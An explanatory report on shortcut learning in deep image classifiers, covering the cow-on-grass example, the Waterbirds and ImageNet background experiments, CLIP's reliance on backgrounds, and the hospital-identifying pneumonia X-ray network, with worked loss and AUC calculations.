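# Why deep networks learn shortcuts such as grass for cows or a metal token for pneumonia

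## What a classifier learns and what makes a feature a shortcut

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel", "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The classifiers discussed here are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers collect correctly labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, so nobody writes the rule the network uses to tell a cow from a camel. Sometimes that rule works well on pictures like those in the collection but relies on something the engineers didn't intend. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped scattered examples of this failure under the name "shortcut learning". Their examples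 include a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and one that predicts pneumonia from signs of which hospital took the X-ray.

### How training works

Suppose there are two classes, and the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. For a picture x, the network computes a score f(x). A positive score means "cow", a negative score means "camel", and the further the score is from zero, the more confident the network is. The margin, m = y · f(x), is positive when the answer is right and grows as the network becomes more confident in that answer.

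A loss function turns the margin into a penalty. The usual choice is the logistic loss, also known as log-loss or cross-entropy:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

With natural logarithms, a score of zero gives a loss of 0.69. A right answer with a margin of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a wrong answer with a margin of −3 gives about 3.05. The loss never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it further.

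Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it. In practice it does this on small batches of pictures, many thousands of times. How strongly any one picture affects the weights depends on the slope of its loss, which has size 1/(1 + e^m) at margin m. This is nearly one for a badly wrong answer, one half at a margin of zero and about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so pictures that the network already classifies correctly with confidence hardly change the weights.

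This calculation uses only scores and labels, with no term for the cow's body or the grass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that a network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives images and labels but no information about what makes a bird a waterbird. Anything in the pixels that correlates with the label can therefore help lower the loss. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) concludes that networks will learn shortcut features as long as those features help with the training objective.

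### A hundred photographs

For example, a hypothetical training set contains 100 photographs, 50 of cows and 50 of camels, each with the animal in clear view. In 95 of them, the animal is a cow on grass or a camel on sand. In the other five, it is a cow on sand or a camel on grass.

The animal's body is the intended feature, the property the designers want the classifier to use (many papers call it the "core feature"). The ground is a spurious cue because it goes with the label in these photographs but is not part of what "cow" means. The 95 photographs in which cue and label agree form the majority group, and the five in which they disagree form the minority group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use the same division in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Predictivity is how often a feature, used alone, gives the right label in the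 training data. Here it is 95% for the ground and 100% for the body. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish predictivity from availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

Suppose a network has picked up nothing except the ground, and gives every picture with grass a score of +s and every picture with sand a score of −s. Its average loss is

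0.95 · log(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.05 · log(1 + e^s)

This loss is lowest at s = log 19, about 2.94, where it equals 0.20. It started at 0.69, so learning the colour of the ground alone has reduced the loss by about 71%. The five minority photographs account for three quarters of the remaining loss.

Because of that remainder, the loss is higher for a rule based on the ground alone than for one based on the animal's body, which can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes. But the ground plus a little memorising can do as well as the body. A network could use the ground for 95 pictures and, for each of the other five, some incidental detail of that particular photograph, such as a fence post or a smudge on the lens. This combination also gets all 100 right, and its loss also approaches zero as the scores grow. A blend of body and ground would do as well. An engineer therefore cannot tell from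 the final training loss which of these rules the network has learned.

A shortcut is a spurious cue that a trained model relies on, so the model does well on data like its training set but fails where the cue no longer holds. In photographs collected to train a cow classifier, grass is a spurious cue even before training, but it becomes a shortcut only if the trained network relies on it.

### Overfitting and random error

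Overfitting is a more familiar failure than shortcut learning. An overfitted network has fitted accidents of its training pictures and does badly on new ones, even from the same source. An internal test, which uses fresh data from the same sources as the training data, therefore exposes overfitting but not shortcuts. If 95% of the fresh photographs also show the animal on its usual ground, a rule based only on grass scores about 95%, which would satisfy most engineers. To detect the shortcut, they need either an external test, on data from other sources where the association is weaker or reversed, or a separate count of the errors in each group.

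Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made such a count in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built a dataset called Waterbirds, a real counterpart of the invented set, by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A standard image network trained on the 4,795 pictures classified all of them correctly. On new pictures its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was only 60.0%. If the errors had been random, every combination would have had about the same error rate, under 3%. Instead, they were concentrated in one combination, which had so few pictures that its errors had little effect on the average.

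The Waterbirds result also shows that a shortcut and overfitting can occur in the same network. The network classified every minority picture correctly in training but misclassified many new ones of the same kind, as expected if it had memorised the training pictures. In their 2020 paper, Sagawa and colleagues reproduced the pattern with synthetic data in which they controlled both features. Large models used the spurious feature for the majority and memorised the minority.

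Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition that makes all these distinctions. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three in use, which define a shortcut as a feature that fails when the data change, a feature with no causal link to the label, or a feature that tiny changes to the input can disrupt. Their own definition compares two features on pairs of inputs where the features conflict. It is too broad to separate shortcuts from ordinary errors, because they prove that where a fully correct feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to that feature.

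### When relying on grass is a mistake

Cows stand on grass more often than camels do, so a person trying to identify a brown shape in fog would be sensible to consider the pasture. It is fair to ask why a network should not do the same.

If mismatched ground in the hundred photographs is equally likely for both animals, and the ground is unrelated to how the animal looks within each class, then grass multiplies the odds of "cow" by 19 (95 to 5), whatever the body looks like. When fog hides the body and the odds are otherwise even, grass raises the probability of a cow to 95%. When the outline favours a camel by 3 to 1, grass still makes "cow" more likely, at about 86%. But when the animal is in plain view and its shape favours a camel by 10,000 to 1, grass only reduces those odds to about 526 to 1. The best possible classifier for these data therefore uses the ground when the animal is hard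 to see, but the ground has almost no effect on its answer when the animal is clearly visible.

Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the cue minus the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier. They measure reliance by presenting many combinations of the cue and the intended feature and comparing how closely the answers follow each one. They can compute the optimal classifier's reliance because they generated the data themselves, whereas nobody knows it exactly for real photographs.

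The optimal reliance on other features is clearly zero when the intended feature completely determines the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that this is true of many image tasks. In Waterbirds, for example, the background adds nothing once the bird's body is known, even in the training data. Some definitions miss this case. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a study of models that choose between optimisation algorithms, call a feature spurious if it carries information about the target, beyond the core feature, during training but not in use. That definition covers the cow in fog but not the cow in plain view, where using grass is least justified.

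So if a network labels a clearly visible camel a cow because of the grass, it is making a mistake even by the standard of its own training data. A network that gives the grass the weight its training data justifies can still go wrong elsewhere. The factor of 19 applies to one collection of photographs, and on a farm where cows stand on sand as often as on grass, the right factor is 1. A proof in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) implies that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training set, so removing that reliance may worsen performance there. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on where the classifier will be used, which can't be determined from the training pictures.

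Where a cue comes from gives some guidance on whether it is a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world, such as that between an animal and its habitat, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. A habitat can still help identify an animal in new places, but there is no reason to expect the signature to. Even so, what counts as spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the bird would be the spurious cue.

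Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, go further and treat "spurious" as a judgement about what a correlation is for. They coded 287 machine-learning papers by the reasons each gave for objecting to a correlation. The most common was that it would not generalise (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), potential harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). Only 4% relied on causation, the textbook criterion in statistics. This report's definitions combine the two most common reasons. A cue is spurious if it is irrelevant to the meaning of the label, and a spurious cue is a shortcut if it fails on data unlike the training set. Deciding whether a cue is spurious therefore requires human judgement about what the label means, while experiments can test whether the cue fails on other data.

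### Sorting rules by the tests they pass

Geirhos and colleagues put that experimental half into a scheme. They sort decision rules by where they work, beginning with every possible rule and narrowing the set with each test. Applied to the hundred photographs, it looks like this:

| Kind of rule | Training data | Internal test | External test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails | "cow" whenever there is sky |
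| Overfitting | works | fails | fails | memorise each photograph |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | "cow" whenever there is grass |
| Intended | works | works | works | "cow" whenever the animal has a cow's body |

Their demonstration used simple images of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and the location. A small network in which every unit connects to every pixel did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once location no longer matched the category, which showed that it had learned location. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned that shortcut, so the rule a network learns depends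 on its architecture as well as the images.

In practice, the categories are less distinct. Whether a rule "works" is a matter of degree, since the grass rule gets 95 of the hundred photographs right. The patchwork of grass and memorised exceptions belongs partly in the second row and partly in the third. The results in the last column also depend on the choice of external test. The grass rule would do as well on photographs from another country where cows graze on grass as it does on an internal test.

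In the stars and moons example, location and shape agreed perfectly, so the training images contained no evidence of which one the network's designers intended. The hundred photographs of cows and camels do contain such evidence, because the grass rule fails on five of them, while the animal's body predicts the label in all of them. A network that used the body alone could bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero.

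Puli and colleagues tested a simplified version of this situation. Each example was a list of 300 numbers. One number, the intended feature, equalled the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label in 90% of examples but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. They trained the simplest kind of classifier, a weighted sum, on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on its training data, with a loss of around one billionth, but scored below 40% on the test data, which is worse than chance. It could have classified both sets perfectly by using only the intended feature. Why does training lead to the shortcut when the intended feature is available and sufficient?

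## The evidence that classifiers use grass and other backgrounds

That question only matters if real image classifiers behave like Puli and colleagues' simplified one. Several controlled experiments show that they do when the shortcut is the background. The most famous example, a classifier that fails to recognise a cow away from grass, does not come from those experiments.

### Three photographs of cows

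The cow example goes back to an illustration in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018), a paper about wildlife cameras. The illustration shows three photographs of cows, each with the top five tags from ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. A cow in a pasture got "Cow", "Pasture" and "Grass" at a confidence of 0.99 each, followed by "No Person" and "Mammal". The other two photographs show cows on a beach, and neither got "Cow" in its top five tags, though one got "Mammal" at 0.96.

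Three hand-picked photographs can't show that grass made the difference. They don't show the same cow on grass and on a beach, so the animal's size, its pose or the light could also explain the result. "Cow" may have been the sixth tag for the beach photographs, since the fifth still had a confidence of 0.97 on one and 0.94 on the other. A tagging service describes the whole scene, so on a beach, tags for water and shore may rank above those for the animal. Beery and colleagues cited the figure to support their claim that vision systems do poorly outside the data they learned from, a point they called anecdotal.

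Arjovsky and colleagues added camels to the cow example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They described a network that learns from images of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, then fails to recognize cows on sandy beaches. They presented this as a thought experiment, not as a measured result.

### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

Beery and colleagues measured how well a network recognises animals at locations that were not in its training pictures. The pictures came from camera traps, which biologists fix in one spot and which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. The dataset has 57,868 images of 15 kinds of animal from 20 locations in the American Southwest. Beery and colleagues trained a network on pictures from ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations.

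On full images, the network's error was 19.06% at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. A shortcut could produce this gap. The mix of species differs between locations, so a network can use familiar scenery to predict which animals are likely, but it can't do this at a new location.

Something other than the surrounding scenery must also contribute, because cropping it out did not close the gap. Beery and colleagues trained another network on rectangular crops around the animals, and its error still rose from 8.14% at familiar locations to 19.56% at new ones. That gap of 11 percentage points was half the earlier network's 22, but the relative increase in error was larger, at 140% compared with 115%. Some cameras used infrared and others a white flash, and the angle and distance of the animals also varied. At one new location, the network mislabelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as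 a raccoon.

Cropping doesn't measure the share due to background either. It makes the animal larger in the picture, which helps recognition wherever the animal is, and the corners of the crop still contain some scenery. To isolate the background's effect, an experimenter has to change only what is behind the animal.

### Birds pasted onto water and forest

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in which each bird's outline is marked pixel by pixel, then pasting them onto scenes from a second collection. Seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests, so the dataset does not test whether classifiers use grass.

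Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show waterbirds on land. The other group sizes follow approximately from that number and the 95% share of matching backgrounds:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,500 |

An ordinary test set would contain too few mismatched pictures to give reliable results for them, so Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the test set. To calculate average accuracy, they weighted the groups back to their training proportions. Ordinary training reached only 60.0% accuracy on the worst group, which must be one of the two mismatched ones. Getting 40% of waterbirds on water wrong, for example, would alone put the average almost nine points below 100%, but the average was 97.3%.

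The effect is even larger when training stops early, before the network has fitted every training picture. Its average accuracy was then 93.8%, but it got only 6.7% of the worst group right, because the background almost completely determined its answers for that group.

A network can learn to recognise the birds in most of the mismatched pictures, such as a gull among bamboo, if it is trained differently. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same pictures to minimise the loss on whichever group was doing worst, again stopping early, and its worst-group accuracy was 86.0%. The main reason for the errors on mismatched pictures is therefore ordinary training, rather than the birds being hard to make out.

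The 60.0% figure is often used as a baseline, but it is less certain than that use suggests. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 70.65% for ordinary training, with an uncertainty of about three points. Some of the labels are also wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a corrected version. These problems don't undermine the main finding. Waterbirds is still useful for studying causes because researchers can shrink or recolour the background, or retrain only the network's last layer. It shows how a network uses a background with a 95% association, but its designers chose that figure, so it doesn't measure how predictive backgrounds are in ordinary photographs.

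### Swapping backgrounds in ordinary photographs

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues studied the backgrounds in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was then the standard training set for image classifiers. They grouped some of its categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and made several altered versions of each picture.

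In one version, the researchers removed the object and filled the hole with a strip of the background. Networks trained on these background-only pictures classified ordinary photographs with about 40–50% accuracy, compared with 11% for random guessing. Part of that accuracy may come from the size of the filled area, which indicates the size of the object. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly.

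Xiao and colleagues tested whether networks use the information in backgrounds even when the object is visible. They cut objects out of pictures and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one set, the new background came from another picture of the same class. In a second set, it came from a picture of a class chosen at random. Both sets have rough edges from cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class. Networks trained on the nine classes were 13 to 22 points less accurate on the second set than on the first, and networks trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 points less accurate.

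Xiao and colleagues found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This figure comes from searching for the most damaging background, and a typical one does far less harm. They also estimated that the network needed the background for about 35% of the test pictures, which it classified correctly when whole but incorrectly once the object was on a random background. For some of these, the network may need both the object and the background, since the estimate includes pictures that it also got wrong from the background alone.

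Xiao and colleagues removed most of this reliance by changing the training data. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored 17.3 points higher on such pictures than one trained on the original pictures, and only about 15% when shown backgrounds alone. It was somewhat less accurate on unaltered photographs, where the background is a useful cue. Both networks had the same architecture, so the reliance must come from which cues are useful in the training pictures.

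Among networks trained on ImageNet, those with higher accuracy were also better at predicting the class from the background alone. But their accuracy fell less when the background was misleading, which suggests that they were also better at recognising the objects. When Xiao and colleagues made the training set sixteen times larger with pictures of the same sort, accuracy improved, but the gap in accuracy between pictures with same-class backgrounds and pictures with random ones hardly changed.

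### CLIP and web-scale training

Xiao and colleagues' networks were trained on a fixed list of labels. Many newer systems build on CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the web. CLIP has one network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text, and training brings the lists for matching pairs closer together. To classify a photograph, a user supplies a set of phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's. This needs no further training, so researchers can test CLIP on a dataset such as Waterbirds without first training it on the dataset's 95% association.

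Background still affects CLIP's accuracy. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. CLIP must have learned these associations from the web. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports about 42% accuracy in distinguishing spiders from crabs when the spiders were shown against a beach, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Other objects in the picture can have the same effect. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), one version of CLIP lost 69.1% of its accuracy on pacifiers when there was no baby in the picture.

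Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a larger test called CounterAnimal from unaltered animal photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations. They labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each species, they kept the backgrounds on which one CLIP model was most and least accurate, provided the difference exceeded five percentage points. The test covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs on the easier backgrounds and 5,926 on the harder ones. The model recognised 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% on grass, and 87.76% of vultures against the sky but 41.84% in trees.

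Every other CLIP model they tested also did worse on the hard half. The table shows some of the results, along with those for two networks trained only on ImageNet. The ViT models are transformers, listed from smallest to largest. LAION-2B is a very large web collection, and DataComp-1B is a more strictly filtered one. The last column gives the error on hard photographs divided by the error on easy ones, calculated from the accuracies.

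| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
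| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

### Misleading backgrounds or harder photographs

CounterAnimal is much larger than the set of beach photographs but has the same weakness. The polar bears on grass are different animals from those on snow, so the photographs may differ in more than background. A vulture in a tree, for example, may be partly hidden by branches or have its wings folded. Selection based on accuracy will pick up anything that makes one set of photographs harder to classify.

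In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation model, which divides a picture into separate objects, then placed each object on plain grey and gave it to CLIP. The gap between the two halves of CounterAnimal fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. By this estimate, background accounts for a little under half of the gap, and the rest comes from the animals or the way people photographed them.

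When the segmentation model found several objects, Rubinstein and colleagues kept the one for which CLIP gave the correct label the highest probability. This is a flaw, because no real user would know the correct label. But the gap was almost the same, at 8.8 points, when they selected the object without using the label. They also tried AlphaCLIP, a variant that also takes the outline as input, and the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. That is weaker evidence that scenery is unimportant, because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

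The same method had a different effect on Waterbirds, where the birds do not differ between backgrounds. Removing the background raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0% when the label guided the choice of object, and to 86.8% when it did not. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) also argues that CounterAnimal mixes reliance on the background with confusion between similar species. It adds that high accuracy does not prove that a model uses the animal, since the background may be contributing.

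The best current test avoids the problem by pasting objects, as Xiao and colleagues did, but with many degrees of mismatch between object and background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes and inserted objects from other classes. They judged how closely an inserted object was related to a background by comparing its class with that of the erased object. Two classes count as close if ten existing classifiers represent them with similar weights.

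Across 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy fell steadily as the distance increased. It was about 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones. The decline remained after Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the object's position and size and for which objects and backgrounds they had used, so it can't be explained by some animals being harder to recognize. When shown backgrounds without any object, six representative models still picked the right class out of a thousand 13.3% of the time on average.

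The result depends on how distance is defined, and the curves looked different when Bersch and colleagues used the meanings of the class names instead of the classifiers' weights. Natural scenes caused most of the decline in accuracy. For a smaller group of backgrounds, often scenes with human-made surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations, but they did not test this.

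They also looked inside one of the models, a vision transformer, which processes an image as small patches before combining them into an answer. In some of its failures, many patches still indicated the correct object, so the network had extracted the intended feature but did not use it. Combining the patches differently improved accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures they analysed. But in most of the additional errors on unrelated backgrounds, few patches indicated the object at all.

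### Whether larger models and more data help

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on background, and that more training data does not help unless it is better filtered. In their table, the drop in accuracy falls from 20.0 points for the smallest model trained on LAION-2B to 10.6 for the largest. For ViT-L/14, increasing LAION from 400 million to two billion pairs reduced the drop only from 17.6 points to 16.0, while using filtered data reduced it to 9.4. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were better at telling real members of a class from misleading look-alikes.

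The improvement from size looks smaller when measured by error ratios. All the models in the table make between 1.7 and 1.9 times as many errors on the hard photographs as on the easy ones, and the ratio does not fall as the models grow. A larger model makes fewer mistakes of every sort, so its drop in accuracy, in percentage points, would shrink even if its reliance on background stayed the same in proportion. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold under a measure that adjusts for overall accuracy. However, Rubinstein and colleagues' experiment suggests that much of the drop is unrelated to background, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from relying less on background.

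Results are also mixed on whether CLIP's training makes it more robust than an ordinary classifier. On CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet networks often lost less accuracy than CLIP models. That comparison favours the ImageNet networks, because the test's photographs were chosen using a CLIP model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier tests, on which CLIP did well, had the opposite bias because their designers chose pictures with ImageNet networks in mind. *From What to How* found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than simple linear classifiers. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* found CLIP more sensitive to the background on Waterbirds than a modified version trained on only 12 million image-text pairs.

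There is a theoretical reason not to expect much from CLIP's training method by itself. Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified version with one intended feature and one background feature. The intended feature has an average value of y, the label (+1 or −1), and a spread of σ. The background feature has an average of μ times a second sign, which almost always equals y in training, and a spread of τ. If μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2 and σ is larger than τ, then with enough data the trained model gets at least a fraction 1 − Φ(κ) of examples wrong when background and label disagree, where

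κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μ) / √((1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μ − 1)²τ²)

and Φ(κ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below κ. With σ = 1, τ = 0.5 and μ = 2, for instance, κ is −0.4. The model is then wrong on at least 66% of the mismatched examples, although it is right on about 98% of the matched ones. A strong, consistent background can therefore dominate even though CLIP learns from captions rather than labels.

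Wang and colleagues checked this with pictures of nine kinds of object, each usually shown on a background of a particular colour. They fine-tuned CLIP on the pictures with captions, and separately with ordinary labels. The captions gave no real advantage when the background colours changed, even when they included the background colour as well as the object.

Chatbots that accept pictures often contain a CLIP-type image network connected to a language model. Wang and colleagues tested two of them, asking each to choose from 20 animal names. LLaVA-1.5 scored 40.1% on easy photographs and 30.1% on hard ones, and MiniGPT-4 scored 48.0% and 39.7%. Both models made so many mistakes on ordinary backgrounds that their smaller drops are not good evidence of greater robustness.

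Such models can also report an absent object because similar scenes usually contain one. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes some of these false reports to learned associations between objects and backgrounds. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduces a benchmark for associations that such models learn from their broad training data, rather than from a dataset built to contain a shortcut. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to how much the commercial models of 2026 depend on background.

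## The metal token and pneumonia in hospital X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), is the source of the best-known medical example of a shortcut. Its results strongly suggest that a network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays used information about which hospital had taken the image. They don't show that the network got this information from a metal token in the image, as the usual account says. The example isn't based on an experiment like pasting the same animal onto a different scene, which can show whether a classifier uses the background of a photograph.

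### Three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. *CheXNet* (2017) had claimed that its model detected pneumonia better than practising radiologists. Zech and colleagues reproduced that model, a DenseNet-121, which is a convolutional network with about seven million weights, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained one copy on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on new patients. They kept the Indiana images for external tests.

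The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Some of this difference comes from how ill the patients were. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which technicians take to the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The labelling method also contributed. Software extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' written reports, and the Mount Sinai software counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

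### What the hospital alone predicts

Accuracy is a poor measure for these data because a program that always predicts "no pneumonia" would be right for about 90% of the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Zech and colleagues used the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

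Now take a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. The test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH, so the prevalences imply roughly these numbers:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 2,869 | 5,519 |
| NIH | 265 | 21,797 |

Of the images with pneumonia, 91.5% are from Mount Sinai, and of those without it, 79.8% are from NIH. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the pneumonia patient is from Mount Sinai and the other patient is from NIH, which happens in 0.915 × 0.798, or about 73%, of pairs. Another 25% of pairs come from a single hospital and tie. The AUC is therefore

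0.7305 + ½ × 0.2524 ≈ 0.857

Zech and colleagues reported 0.861 for this rule. The calculated value differs slightly because pneumonia was a little more common in the Mount Sinai test images than in the whole collection. Their accuracy figures imply a rate of about 35.8% in those test images, and using that rate in the calculation gives 0.860.

### The network within each hospital and across them

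The table gives the AUC of each network on each set of test images, with the hospital rule for comparison.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals, where knowing the hospital can't help rank patients. Training on images from both hospitals hardly changed the results within either one, so nearly all the gain came from comparing patients across hospitals.

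The published figures show how large that gain was. If a is the network's success rate on pairs with a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH, and b its success rate on the reverse pairs, then

0.931 ≈ 0.730a + 0.185 × 0.805 + 0.067 × 0.733 + 0.017b

Since b can't be more than 1, a must be at least 0.98. So the network ranked almost all these pairs correctly, although it misranked 20–27% of pairs from the same hospital.

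A network may do well on these pairs for reasons other than recognizing the hospital. The same calculation gives a success rate of 89–91% for the network trained only at Mount Sinai, which had no NIH images in its training data and so could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer at NIH. Mount Sinai's patients may have looked sicker, or their images may have had more of the features that go with illness at any hospital.

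Much of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana would occur even if the network worked equally well everywhere, because the Indiana test has no pairs of X-rays that combine NIH and Mount Sinai to raise the score. The fall is therefore weaker evidence that the shortcut failed than it seems. In Indiana, the jointly trained network did about as well as it did within Mount Sinai, and better than either network trained at one hospital. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its score is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

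The networks trained at a single hospital give a fairer comparison. Each did significantly worse at the other large hospital than at the one where it was trained, which suggests that it had learned something specific to that hospital's images or labels. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, though a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed with so few cases.

### Where the token comes in

According to Geirhos and colleagues, the network could make reasonably good predictions from the hospital and its pneumonia rate "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, go further, saying that Zech and colleagues showed that pneumonia networks relied on hospital-specific metal tokens instead of features relevant to pneumonia. Mahmood et al. (2021), in *Detecting Spurious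 Correlations in Radiology*, also say the networks relied on the tokens.

The token is a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to show the patient's left or right side, and its style differs between hospitals. In the 2018 paper, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and the token appears in that network's heatmaps. The network was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. This shows that the images contain information about which hospital they came from, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

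The network trained to identify the hospital could also do so without the token. Its last convolutional layer divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid, and Zech and colleagues calculated how strongly each region, taken alone, indicated the right hospital. In 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 regions indicated it with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such regions. The token stood out only after they subtracted the average across the picture. The regions aren't fully independent, because convolutions mix in information from neighbouring parts of the image. Even so, traces of the hospital seem to be nearly everywhere in the image, perhaps because of the scanner's settings or the way the image files were compressed.

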